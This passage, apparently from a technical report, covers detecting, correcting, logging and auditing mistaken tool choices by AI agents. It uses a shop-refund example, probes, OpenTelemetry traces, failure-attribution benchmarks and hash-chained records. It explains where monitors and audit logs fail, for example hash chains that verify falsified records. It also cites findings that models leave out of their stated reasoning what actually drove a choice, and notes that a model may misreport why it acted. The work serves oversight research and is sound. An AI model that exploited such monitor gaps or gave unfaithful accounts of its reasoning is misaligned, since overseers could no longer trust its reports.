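The scores are also likely to be lower in practice. For needless and missed calls, Ke and colleagues ran each prompt eight times and kept only those the model got right every time or wrong every time, which removed the borderline cases. Some of the needless calls may be easy to predict from the prompt. Qwen3-4B called a tool on 53% of prompts that offered no tools and on 1% of those that offered one unsuitable tool, so a probe could score well by detecting whether the prompt offered a tool. None of the tests required a choice between two applicable tools, so they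 provide no evidence about substitution.

When Qwen3-4B reasoned before acting, a probe detected needless calls better at the end of the reasoning (AUROC 0.79) than at the end of the prompt (only 0.61). The model seems to make the choice while it reasons.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a system makes 10,000 dispatches and 3% of them are wrong. A detector flags 80% of the wrong dispatches and 10% of the correct ones. It catches 240 of the 300 errors but also flags 970 of the 9,700 correct dispatches, so only about 20% of its 1,210 alarms are real.

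In general, if *π* is the share of dispatches that are wrong, *r* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of right ones that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. Errors are usually much more common in test sets than they would be in a working system. If 30% of dispatches were wrong, as in some of these tests, 77% of the same detector's alarms would be real. If only 3% were wrong, the detector would have to reduce the share of correct dispatches it flags from 10% to about 2.5% for at least half of its alarms to be real.

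A detector is therefore more useful when applied to the types of call that go wrong most often. In the invented test of the shop's agent, nine of the 24 refund calls were wrong. If the detector performed equally well on refund calls, about 83% of its alarms on them would be correct.

### When a check is worth its cost

A false alarm may still be acceptable if checking is cheap and the error would be expensive. Let *p* be the probability that a call is wrong, *s* the chance that a check puts a wrong call right, *L* the loss this prevents, *c* the cost of the check, and *h* the average harm it does to a right call through delay or a mistaken reversal. The check is worthwhile if

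*p* × *s* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

Suppose a clerk at the shop can review a call for $1 and corrects 90% of the wrong ones, a wrong call costs $20, and reviewing a right call does 10 cents of harm. With the 3% error rate above, reviewing every call saves 54 cents per call but costs about $1.10, so it loses money. Reviewing only flagged calls saves $3.57 per flagged call and costs $1.08. If the error is a needless order lookup that costs 50 cents, reviewing even the flagged calls loses money. The detector must also cost less than the roughly 30 cents per dispatch it saves in the $20 case.

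Developers can measure the benefit of a review instead of guessing *s* and *h*. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each proposed tool call to a review or to immediate execution, then compared how often the whole task succeeded. This comparison includes a review's later effects, such as the agent taking a different path. In a simulated shop from τ-bench, reviews raised the success rate for several groups of order-handling calls. In ToolSandbox, another test of tool use, the effect varied with the agent and the ability under test. Sawarni and colleagues warn that a review can make the result worse.

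### Correcting the choice automatically

If a probe can detect an error, the system could change the model's choice without human involvement. Ke and colleagues did this by adding a vector to the model's activations, much as Wu and colleagues steered between tools. When the probe predicted a needless call, they pushed the model away from calling, and when it predicted a missed call, they pushed it towards calling. Averaged over the six models, needless calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and correct calls on prompts that needed a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. The probe was essential to this result. When they pushed Qwen3-14B away from calling on every prompt, its calls on prompts without any tools fell from 42% to 2%, but its correct calls on prompts that needed a tool also fell, from 77% to 58%.

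Errors in this task are unusually easy to correct, because a model that stops making a needless call has usually done the right thing. When there are more options, a correction can make the model switch from one wrong action to another. Suppose the shop's agent internally scores refund at 5, order lookup at 4 and billing at 3. Lowering the refund score by 2 makes the agent choose order lookup, which is still wrong.

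Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, measured how often this happens on When2Call, where the model has to call, ask, decline or answer directly. A probe looked for particular kinds of error, such as calling a tool when the model should have declined, and an added vector pushed the model towards the action that would be right for that error. On Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, the probe flagged 293 decisions:

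| Decision before the correction | Right afterwards | Same wrong action | A different wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (200) | 107 | 47 | 46 |
| Right (93) | 41 | – | 52 |

Of the 153 wrong decisions the intervention changed, 107 became correct and 46 became wrong in another way. It also broke 52 correct decisions, more than half of those it affected, for a net gain of 55. The same change can correct a mistake, replace it with another, or introduce one. For example, if the model asks for details instead of calling a flight search, that is right when the user left out the departure city. Asking is a different mistake if no tool can answer the request, and a new one if the user gave every detail, because the original call was right.

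The net gain also depends on how common errors are. Phi-3.5-mini originally made 264 correct decisions in this test, and the intervention broke about 20% of them. In the system with 10,000 dispatches and 3% errors, the same rate would break about 1,900 correct dispatches, with only 300 wrong ones to fix. Raising the probe's threshold would not solve this, because the intervention broke more than half of the correct decisions even among those the probe flagged most confidently.

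Results on other models were mixed. On Qwen3-8B, 38 of the 52 wrong decisions that changed became right, and none of the 211 right decisions became wrong. But the probe had triggered an intervention on only six of those right decisions, too few to show that intervening on them is safe. Qwen3-8B met the criteria for a successful repair that Li and Li had set in advance. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B did not, because their results were too uncertain. On Mistral-7B, pushing in random directions worked better on average than the calculated correction.

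### Asking, declining or escalating

When a choice looks suspicious, the system can replace it with another, ask the user, decline to act or pass the case to a person. Since most alarms may be false, the effect of that action on right choices matters as much as its effect on wrong ones.

| Response to an alarm | If the call was wrong | If the call was right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct it automatically | It may become right, or wrong in another way | It may become wrong |
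| Ask the user | It becomes right if the user has the missing information | The user answers a needless question |
| Decline to act | The harm doesn't occur, but the request remains unmet | The system creates an omission |
| Escalate to a person | The person can usually put it right | The user waits and the shop pays for staff time |

Asking the user works best when they know something the agent doesn't, such as an order number, but it works badly when the agent is unsure which tool to use. For example, a customer who believes the shop charged them twice will probably agree to a refund, whether or not they are owed one.

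Deciding when to ask also requires a threshold. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate but still helped to rank cases. A rule such as "ask when confidence is below 80%" might therefore rarely apply. The shop could instead set the threshold from past cases, for example so that the agent asks about the tenth of refunds where it is least confident.

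After the user approves an action, the harness should run the stored call rather than have the model write it again, because it is difficult to check whether two versions of a call are the same action. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should ask before acting, a strict rule accepted only 57.9% of calls to the proposed tool as the same action. In the study that supplied most of those calls, two human reviewers put the true share at 94% and 96%.

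Escalation is the safest response for actions the shop can't undo, provided the clerks can handle the number of alarms. A clerk who finds four false alarms for every real one may start approving everything. For "I was charged twice", the shop can hold the refund and have the billing subagent read the card records first, which takes less effort than escalating. If the alarm was false, the customer waits a little longer for the refund, and if it was real, the shop learns what happened before it sends any money.

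## Logging dispatches and tracing a failure back to one

Even a good detector misses some wrong dispatches, and the shop may learn of one only when a customer complains a week later. Someone then has to reconstruct the choice from the trace, the recorded sequence of model outputs, calls and results in that run. A trace usually includes the tool that ran and what it returned, but often omits the other tools the model could have picked and their descriptions at the time. Without these, a reviewer can't tell what kind of mistake the model made.

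### What a dispatch record needs

A dispatch record is an entry that the system writes each time it chooses a tool, subagent or model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends that the harness write these entries, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

Suppose a customer writes "I was charged twice", the shop's agent refunds $40 straight away, and the second charge turns out to have been a temporary hold. This is the record of that choice, with invented details:

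| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "I was charged twice", from a logged-in customer | Whether the message needed a call at all (over-dispatch) |
| Candidate set, with description versions | Order lookup (v3), refund (v7), cancellation (v2), billing subagent (v4) | Whether a better option was available (substitution) |
| Choice | Refund, order 5512, $40 | Whether the agent called nothing (omission) |
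| Scores | Refund 0.52, billing 0.41, order lookup 0.05, cancellation 0.02 | Whether the choice was close, or a threshold was wrong |
| Model and harness versions | Model release of 3 November, harness 2.8 | Whether an update caused the error, or a router picked the wrong model |
| Permissions | May refund up to $50, may delegate to billing | Whether the agent passed over an option or had no access to it |
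| Brief | None, because the agent didn't delegate | Whether the right subagent got the wrong task |
| Result | Refund sent | Whether the chosen option ran, or the harness fell back on another |
| Parent step | The customer's message | Whether the error began with an earlier choice |

A reviewer with the full record can see that billing was in the candidate set and that the agent was allowed to use it, so the refund was a substitution. If the record left out the candidate set, the reviewer couldn't rule out an over-dispatch by an agent that had no way to check the charge.

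The record needs to include the version of each description because a tool can keep its name while its text changes. If the shop has rewritten the refund tool's description since the complaint, a reviewer who replays the message with the current text may see the right tool chosen and mistakenly conclude that nothing went wrong.

Copying every tool definition into every record would add roughly 200 kilobytes of text per round for the 58 tools in Anthropic's example. The harness can instead store each version of a definition once and put only its hash, a short fingerprint of the text, in the record. Shah and Kathrotia use hashes this way. Their records averaged 524 bytes and typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond to write. They suggest keeping full text, such as customers' messages, in a separate store with restricted access.

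The scores will often be missing when an agent built on a closed model makes the choice itself, but a separate router always has them. If Switchcraft sends a message to a model that fails, a reviewer can tell from its eight probabilities whether it misjudged the model or applied too low a threshold. Routers and preselectors therefore need their own records, which the agent's record can list as its parent step. If a preselector drops the billing subagent, the agent's record contains only a list without billing, so the reviewer needs the preselector's record to find out why.

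### Omissions leave no call to log

Many logs add an entry only when a tool runs, so they miss cases where an agent reassures the customer without checking anything. In the invented test of 100 messages, such a log would have 81 entries and cover 21 of the 26 errors. It would miss the five omissions and the 14 replies that rightly used no tool. A log of opened skills would also miss the many runs in which Liu and colleagues' agents opened none.

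The harness can avoid this by writing a record in every round, with "none" as the choice when the model answers in words. That record still doesn't show whether the agent should have called something. For foreseeable omissions, Shah and Kathrotia record the obligations in force at each step. The shop could require the agent to consult the card records before answering a complaint about a charge, and the harness could flag any run that ends with this obligation unmet.

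### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and many monitoring products can read its data. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation with a link to the span that started it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define spans for calling a model, running a tool and invoking an agent, and give standard names to the fields in those spans.

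These conventions are still changing. According to a version history by the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added a field for tool definitions, 1.39 covered MCP, 1.40 added a span for searches, and 1.41 required every tool span's name to include the tool's name. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository. Boyu Wang (2026), on the blog of the software company TrueFoundry, found that the new repository had no official release by 21 August and still marked the conventions as "Development".

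The table below compares the dispatch record with OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, as they stood before the move. The software records an "opt-in" field only if the developer turns it on.

| Dispatch record | Closest OpenTelemetry field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Input messages | Opt-in |
| Candidate set | Tool definitions | Opt-in, not recommended by default |
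| Choice | Name of the tool or agent | Tool name required since 1.41, agent name when available |
| Scores | None | – |
| Model version | Model requested, model that answered | When available, recommended |
| Harness version | Agent version, which covers it only in part | When available |
| Permissions | None | – |
| Brief | Input messages of the subagent | Opt-in |
| Result | Input messages of the next round, or a result field on the tool span | Opt-in for the messages |
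| Parent step | Parent span | Part of every trace |

With OpenTelemetry's default settings, a trace of the mistaken refund would show that the refund tool ran and probably which model called it, but not the customer's message or the other tools available. The defaults omit these because messages are likely to contain personal data and tool definitions can be very large.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has no field for rejected candidates. If the developer turns on tool definitions, a reviewer can work out the rejected tools by removing the called one from the list, but can't see how close any of them came to being chosen. The conventions do include an opt-in field for the identifier and relevance score of each document that a search returns. A developer who uses a search to shortlist tools could log the shortlist in this field, but it would not include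 the tools that the search left out.

Developers can also add their own fields to a span. The shop could add the permissions, the scores and a hash of each description, but it would have to configure a monitoring product to interpret these fields.

### Monitoring many runs

A single record helps explain one failure, but a developer who counts records across thousands of runs can notice a problem before anyone complains. The simplest measures are each tool's share of calls, the share of runs with no calls, and the share of calls that the system refused or passed to a fallback.

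A span for a model call can include the reason the model stopped writing. Examples in the documentation of Honeycomb, a monitoring company, include "stop" for an ordinary reply and "tool_calls" for a request to run a tool. The useful measure for finding omitted tool calls is the share of runs in which the model never requested a tool. Counting "stop" would not reveal them, because every completed run ends with an ordinary reply.

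These shares can hide opposite errors that cancel out. In the shop's test of 100 messages, the agent dispatched nothing on 19, close to the correct 20, despite five omissions and six over-dispatches. The billing subagent's share is more revealing, since it received 11 messages and should have received 20. But a live system has no gold labels, so the shop would see only the 11.

It can still watch for changes. If a tool's true share is *p* and the shop counts *n* messages, chance alone typically moves the measured share by about

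√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error of an 11% share is about 3 percentage points with 100 messages and 1 point with 1,000. If billing's share falls from 11% to 6% between two days with 1,000 messages each, chance is an unlikely explanation. Customers might have had fewer billing problems that day, or an edited description might have made the agent stop delegating. To distinguish these causes, the shop can send the same set of labelled messages through the agent every day. If billing's share of those messages also falls, the agent has changed, and the version fields in the dispatch records narrow down the cause.

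Omissions don't appear among the calls, so a clerk can estimate how common they are by reading a random sample of the runs without a call. In the test, five of the 19 messages without a dispatch (26%) were omissions. If live traffic had the same rate, a sample of 200 such runs would usually give an estimate within about 6 percentage points of it.

Refusals and fallbacks need separate counts because they have different causes. A rise in calls to tools that don't exist may come from the model, while a rise in calls without permission may come from a change to the agent's access. In a silent fallback, the harness or provider uses another option without reporting it, and the reply may look normal. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, which can reveal a fallback to another model. The two names can also differ when there was no fallback. For example,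 a request for `gpt-4` can return the more exact name `gpt-4-0613`. The monitoring program therefore needs a list of equivalent names.

### Finding the decisive step

When a run fails, the visible error may come long after the choice that caused it. Suppose the orchestrator instructs the billing agent to reverse a charge as a duplicate, though nobody has checked that it is one. The billing agent reverses a legitimate payment, and the orchestrator tells the customer that the problem is solved. The last two steps also look wrong, but they follow from the first instruction. Failure attribution is the attempt to identify the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step where a correction would have let the run succeed.

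Tracing a failed multi-agent run back to the step that caused the failure is hard. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the best of the three methods first tested on *Who&When*, a 2025 benchmark of such runs, found the right step in only 14.2% of cases. On 126 failures from the benchmark, always blaming the first step is right 15.9% of the time, so those methods were probably no better than a fixed guess.

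For *TRAIL*, also from 2025, people marked the type and position of each error they found in the traces, without assuming that a run has one decisive error. Long-context models did poorly at locating these errors. The categories include wrong choices of tool, so *TRAIL* is more relevant to dispatch than a benchmark that covers only which agent was at fault.

### Using links between errors

One error often leads to another, and Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, used this to improve on a language model that reads each trace without such help. From annotated traces, they calculate how often error *A* comes before error *B*, and how much more common *B* is in runs that contain *A*:

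precedence = runs in which *A* came first ÷ runs with both, leaving out ties

increase = share of runs with *A* that contain *B* − share of runs without *A* that contain *B*

weight = √(precedence × increase)

Suppose 20 of 100 failed runs contain a wrong tool choice. An unsupported claim appears in 12 of those 20 runs and in 16 of the other 80, so the increase is 0.60 − 0.20, or 0.40. If the wrong tool choice came first in nine of the 12 runs with both errors, the precedence is 0.75 and the weight is about 0.55. For TRAIL, EDGE keeps links with a weight of at least 0.35.

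A language model then reads a failed trace together with these links and lists the errors it finds. In a second pass, it looks for further errors that the links suggest. For example, if it first found a wrong tool choice, it would then check for unsupported claims.

Hou and colleagues tested EDGE on TRAIL's 148 traces, which come from general assistant tasks (GAIA) and software repairs (SWE-bench). Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved the best results:

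| Measure | GAIA, without EDGE | GAIA, with EDGE | SWE-bench, without EDGE | SWE-bench, with EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of error (F1) | 33.5% | 42.1% | 26.7% | 39.0% |
| Positions of errors | 35.7% | 30.2% | 6.4% | 16.6% |
| Type and position together | 13.7% | 15.3% | 1.4% | 2.0% |

EDGE therefore mainly helps a model recognise which errors occurred. Even with it, the model rarely identifies both the type and the position of an error, which a developer would need to trace a failure to a particular dispatch. Hou and colleagues also built the links in this test from the same traces they scored. When they built the links from other traces, the F1 score on 25 unseen ones rose by 8.4 points for Mistral Small 3.1 and 2.4 for GPT-oss-120B, in a single run for each model.

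Hou and colleagues report the gains by broad groups of errors, which mix wrong tools with other mistakes. The largest gains were in planning and coordination, where GPT-oss-120B found 46.6% of the errors with EDGE and 9.0% without it. Detection of system execution errors improved little or got worse.

EDGE also tests whether some of its links are causal. A language model rewrites the step containing error *A*, the run's reasoning continues from there, and another model checks whether *B* still occurs. This is a poor test for wrong tool choices because all tool outputs keep their original values. If the rewritten step sends "I was charged twice" to billing, the agent should receive a card record, but the replay can only return outputs from the original run. The test can therefore miss the information the right tool would return, which is the main benefit of choosing it.

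### Ranking the steps of a run

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, use a much simpler program to find the decisive step. It turns each step's text into counts of words and short strings of characters, giving more weight to rare ones, and adds up the learned value of each feature to get a score. In training, it compares the decisive step with every other step in the same run and reduces

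log(1 + e^−(score of decisive step − score of other step))

This quantity shrinks as the decisive step's lead grows. In a new run, RecordRoute picks the step with the highest score, and a second small classifier identifies the kind of error in that step.

Duan and colleagues tested it on three collections of failed runs. One, the benchmark *Who&When Pro*, contains errors that its makers inserted deliberately, and the other two contain natural failures.

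| Collection | Failed runs | Average steps per run | RecordRoute | ASCon, a trained rival | Best fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who&When Pro* (inserted) | 6,257 | 6 | 90.9% | 78.1% | 49.4% (last) |
| *Who&When*, part (natural) | 126 | 9 | 37.5% | 34.9% | 15.9% (first) |
| *TraceElephant* (natural) | 218 | 27 | 27.1% | 18.8% | 8.7% (middle) |

The results on natural failures are far better than a fixed guess but much lower than the 90.9% for inserted errors. Longer runs explain part of the drop. RecordRoute may also have learned to recognise signs of how the errors were inserted. When Duan and colleagues masked all content words and numbers and left out the task, RecordRoute still found 86.8% of the inserted errors. It could hardly have judged whether an agent's choice suited the request without those words. On *TraceElephant*, Qwen2.5-14B, a small language model from 2024,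 reached 23.9% without training on the task, getting only seven fewer runs right than RecordRoute.

RecordRoute also has trouble with agent frameworks it wasn't trained on. When Duan and colleagues left one framework out of training at a time, RecordRoute found 49.0% of the inserted errors in the omitted frameworks, while always picking the last step found 49.4%. It beat that rule on seven of the eight frameworks but did badly on the one that supplied more than half of the runs. A team with its own framework would therefore need to label some of its own failures before relying on RecordRoute.

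RecordRoute may be most useful for shortening the search. On the natural failures from *Who&When*, the decisive step was among its top three choices 77.8% of the time, so a reviewer could often read three steps instead of nine. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also did better with less of the trace. In a test with 128 inserted failures, it named the right kind of error 45% of the time when it was given only the step RecordRoute had picked, and 34% when it was given the whole trace with that step marked.

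Duan and colleagues give no separate results for wrong tools, so it's unclear how well RecordRoute would trace a substitution. An omission may be even harder to trace, because the decisive step contains only a plausible reply and no unusual call. Either way, the shop would have to confirm the suspected step, for example by replaying the run from that step in a simulated shop with a different choice.

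### What ordinary traces lack

Attribution also fails when the trace doesn't contain the cause. Suppose a customer begins a long conversation by asking the shop not to refund anything yet. The harness later replaces the early messages with a summary to save space, and the summary leaves out that instruction. The agent then issues a refund. In the trace, the refund call looks like the first mistake, although the agent could no longer see the instruction. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

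Shah and Kathrotia call each such movement of information a state transfer. They define eight, including reading a tool's output, summarising old messages, writing to long-term memory, delegating to a subagent and undoing earlier work. At each transfer, the harness records the input, the output, where the information came from and which permissions applied. Existing logs often lack some of these details. When other researchers replayed agent logs through a program that checks safety rules, the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and the program flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

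To test their records, Shah and Kathrotia wrote 240 runs, half of which had a fault. Each of the six kinds of fault, such as a summary that dropped a constraint or an approval that the system used twice, appeared in 20 runs.

| Record | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
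| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The difference is so large partly because Shah and Kathrotia designed their records for the same transfers where they placed the faults. The 16.7% for a log of tool calls equals the share of faults that belong to each of the six kinds, so a different mix could have changed the ranking. None of the faults was a wrong choice of tool, so the test can't show how much these records would help trace one.

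The fields that link each piece of information to its source mattered most. Without them, the share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. These links would also help with misrouting, since a reviewer could trace a mistaken refund to the summary or brief behind it. The proposed format covers several other parts of a dispatch record, including hashes of the tool definitions, the permissions, and the task given to a subagent. It has no field for the scores of options the agent rejected or for a decision to call nothing. Because a harness can write transfer records as OpenTelemetry spans, the shop could add those two fields without replacing its existing monitoring.

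## Whether dispatch decisions can be audited

An auditor needs more than a developer who is looking for a bug, because the auditor has to defend the verdict to somebody else, such as a customer, an insurer or a regulator. Take the $40 refund that the shop's agent sent for a charge that was only a temporary hold. An auditor could ask four questions about it:

- What did the agent choose, and from which options?
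- Did the shop's rules permit that choice?
- Who answers for the mistake?
- Why did the agent choose the refund tool and not the billing subagent?

A good record can show what the agent chose, if someone can confirm it without relying on the harness. It can also show whether the choice was permitted, if the rule is precise and the record contains every fact the rule depends on. It can show which components handled the request, but which company or employee is responsible for them depends on contracts and law. It can't show why the model made that choice, because the cause of a choice is not an event that a harness can record.

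### What the record has to support

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, name five properties that an agent's records need before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict:

- *Action recoverability.* The record contains every action that matters, in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- *Lifecycle coverage.* It also contains retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs.
- *Policy checkability.* A program can decide from the record whether the agent kept each rule.
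- *Responsibility attribution.* The record links each action to the agents, skills and people behind it.
- *Evidence integrity.* Nobody can alter the record unnoticed.

None of the five concerns why a model made a choice.

A policy check has three possible results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. Suppose the shop requires a look at the card records before any refund for a duplicate charge. If the harness doesn't log what the billing subagent does, nobody can check whether that rule was followed, even if the log contains many other events. A missing approval entry may mean that nobody approved the refund or that the harness didn't record the approval. A permitted choice can also be wrong. The $40 refund was within the agent's $50 limit, so an audit that checked only the limit would pass it.

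Nian and colleagues argue that current systems fall short, citing a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. These findings are weak evidence about auditing because they are weaknesses in code, not gaps in records. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a project without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

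Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools, checks each call against the developer's rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed record of the decision. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that its developers had prepared, and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. A delay this small is a poor reason not to record what an agent did and whether it was allowed to. But Aegis mainly records which component made the call, not the whole chain of delegation behind it.

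### Who answers for a choice

The chain of dispatches matters to an audit when the component that acts isn't the one that made the mistake. For example, a billing subagent might reverse a valid charge because it received a faulty brief.

But even a complete record can't establish who is accountable, because it can show whose component did what but not who had a duty to prevent the error. One company may have trained the orchestrator's model, another may have written the misleading tool description, and a developer at the shop may have let the agent reverse charges without approval.

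Sometimes the chain is missing because the text has passed through other systems, such as a ticketing system that strips out agents' names. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signature in each agent's writing. In their tests it matched 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. After they removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. Such a signature may give an investigator a lead but can't replace a log.

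### What a hash chain proves

Evidence integrity often relies on a hash chain. Each entry's hash is a fingerprint of its own text together with the previous entry's hash. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes (real ones are much longer):

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer writes "I was charged twice" | – | 3f9a |
| 2 | Agent calls refund, order 5512, $40 | 3f9a | b071 |
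| 3 | Refund sent | b071 | 58ce |

Suppose somebody edits entry 2 so that the agent appears to have called billing. The new text doesn't produce the hash b071, so the entry fails the check. If the editor also replaces that hash, the replacement won't match the one stored in entry 3.

Anyone who controls the whole file can get around this by recalculating every hash from entry 2 onwards. The shop can detect such a rewrite if it has recorded the latest hash, 58ce, with an outside time-stamping service, because the rewritten chain would end in a different hash. It can also sign the entries, which lets outsiders check whose key signed them.

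None of this proves that the entries were true when the harness wrote them. If the harness had falsely recorded a call to billing from the start, the chain would still verify. It would also verify if the harness had left out a call, because the next entry would link to the last one recorded.

### When the harness is the only witness

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that a hash chain can verify false records. They added a hash chain to Aider, a coding harness, and made Aider write 28 false records. Half left out the model's reply, and half contained a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified all 28.

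Records can also mislead by accident. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this reason, or because of an invalid argument, in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. An auditor reading such a record would mistake the model's second attempt for its first choice. Of the 365 records that the researchers had not altered, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

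A logged decision may also be a software default that the model did not choose. In the experiments in *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), the software filled in a preset decision whenever it could not extract one from the model's output. The logs did not distinguish these defaults from decisions the model had written.

Reading the record more carefully does not reliably reveal such faults. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, showed models and people the changed records and the originals, and asked whether anyone had altered them.

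| Reader | Altered records flagged | Original records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

The same models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, but they were much worse at judging their own evidence. They overestimated the share of their citations that had support other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. A fluent and correct answer from a model that reads logs is therefore weak evidence that the log is complete.

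Dai and colleagues solve this with a second log that the harness can't write to. One part stores every request to the model and every reply, and the other stores the programs that the harness starts and the files that change. A program then compares this log with the harness's record to find missing and invented entries. In 84 runs with GPT-5.5, using rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on the unaltered records, though it reported 15 records from which SWE-agent had dropped calls.

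In an earlier test, the program found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 originals, until the researchers added exemptions written partly after reading those records. All the tests used short coding tasks, so performance on long customer conversations is unknown. The check also works only if the operator of the second log is honest or the model's provider keeps copies too. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the second log exactly.

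Such a log would be especially useful for auditing dispatch because each request to the model normally includes the tool definitions. An auditor could use it to confirm both the candidates the model was given and the one it chose, but not what a preselector did inside the harness without calling a model. Few developers have anything like it. In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness wrote the log.

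### Following a claim back to its evidence

Even a complete record can take hours to read. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that lets a reviewer start from an agent's conclusion and work backwards. It copies the session's messages, calls and results, groups them into steps, and links the steps with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". If the shop's agent told a customer "the second charge was a duplicate", the reviewer would look for a card record linked to that claim. If they found only a refund call, they would know that the claim had not been checked.

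In one of two case studies, a coding agent wrote and tested a function before checking how the existing code handled missing data. It then added a fix and another test. Its final message reported one successful test run, but the graph showed which test had covered which behaviour, so a reviewer could see how much the claim of success covered.

LEDGER makes evidence easier to find but not more trustworthy. A model groups the steps and chooses which links to draw. Kim, Miao and Liu warn that these choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original entries available. In the two case studies, those entries came from Codex, so anything Codex left out would also be missing from the graph. The case studies also don't show whether LEDGER helps reviewers find more errors or work faster.

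### Whether to believe a stated reason

An auditor who wants to know why an agent chose the refund tool could ask it, or read the reasoning it wrote before the call. An explanation written after the call can't have caused the choice. The earlier reasoning may have, but it may also leave out what mattered. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper that Kim, Miao and Liu cite, found that models often used a hint planted in a question without mentioning it in their reasoning. The same could easily happen when models choose tools. When Li and colleagues gave models two tools that differed only in name, the models nearly always picked the first. A justification based on that tool's features would look plausible in a log but have little to do with the choice.

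*Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests whether models' outputs depend on the intermediate steps they write down, for example by editing a step and checking whether the output changes to match. On a set of code problems, Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed such edits less faithfully than smaller Llama and Falcon models did. When a tool computed the final result from the written steps, the mismatch nearly disappeared. The shop could do the same by having the model fill in a form (type of complaint, card records checked or not) and letting a fixed program use it to pick the tool. The form would then determine the dispatch, although the model could still fill it in wrongly.

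Asking for a reason can also change the choice. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) asks models whether they need a tool and then tells them to answer the original request. It counts a mismatch when a model answers yes but calls no tool, or answers no but calls one. The paper notes that a model is more likely to act consistently with an answer already in its context. A logged reason that matches the call is therefore poor evidence of what the model would have done if it hadn't been asked for a reason.

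Behavioural tests don't rely on the model's account of its choice. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) adds a "canary" to the agent's tool list, a copy of a real tool with one property changed so that it no longer suits the task. The shop could add a copy of order lookup described as having data only up to 2024. An agent that picks the copy to look up last week's order has ignored how current the data is. The test identifies a cause more specifically than the label "wrong tool" does and, unlike Chen's attention measurements, works on closed models.

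### Replaying a choice

Replay applies the same idea to a logged case. The shop sends the logged input to the same model many times, doesn't run the resulting calls, and counts the choices. Suppose the agent picks the refund tool in 6 of 20 runs and the billing subagent in the other 14. The estimated rate of wrong picks is 30%, but 20 runs leave a lot of uncertainty. A standard formula for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

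(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the measured rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* is 1.96. Here it gives about 15% to 52%. With 60 wrong picks in 200 runs, the interval narrows to between 24% and 37%.

To look for a cause, the shop can change one part of the input and count the wrong picks again. Suppose it removes the words "billing problems" from the refund tool's description, and the wrong picks fall from 6 in 20 runs to 1 in 20. If the words made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 9% of the time, so the shop needs more runs. A fall from 30 in 100 to 5 in 100 would be convincing evidence that the words make this error more likely on this input. That is probably the most useful answer to "why" that an outside auditor can get, but it wouldn't explain why the agent picked the refund tool on the day of the complaint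 and not on another run with the same input.

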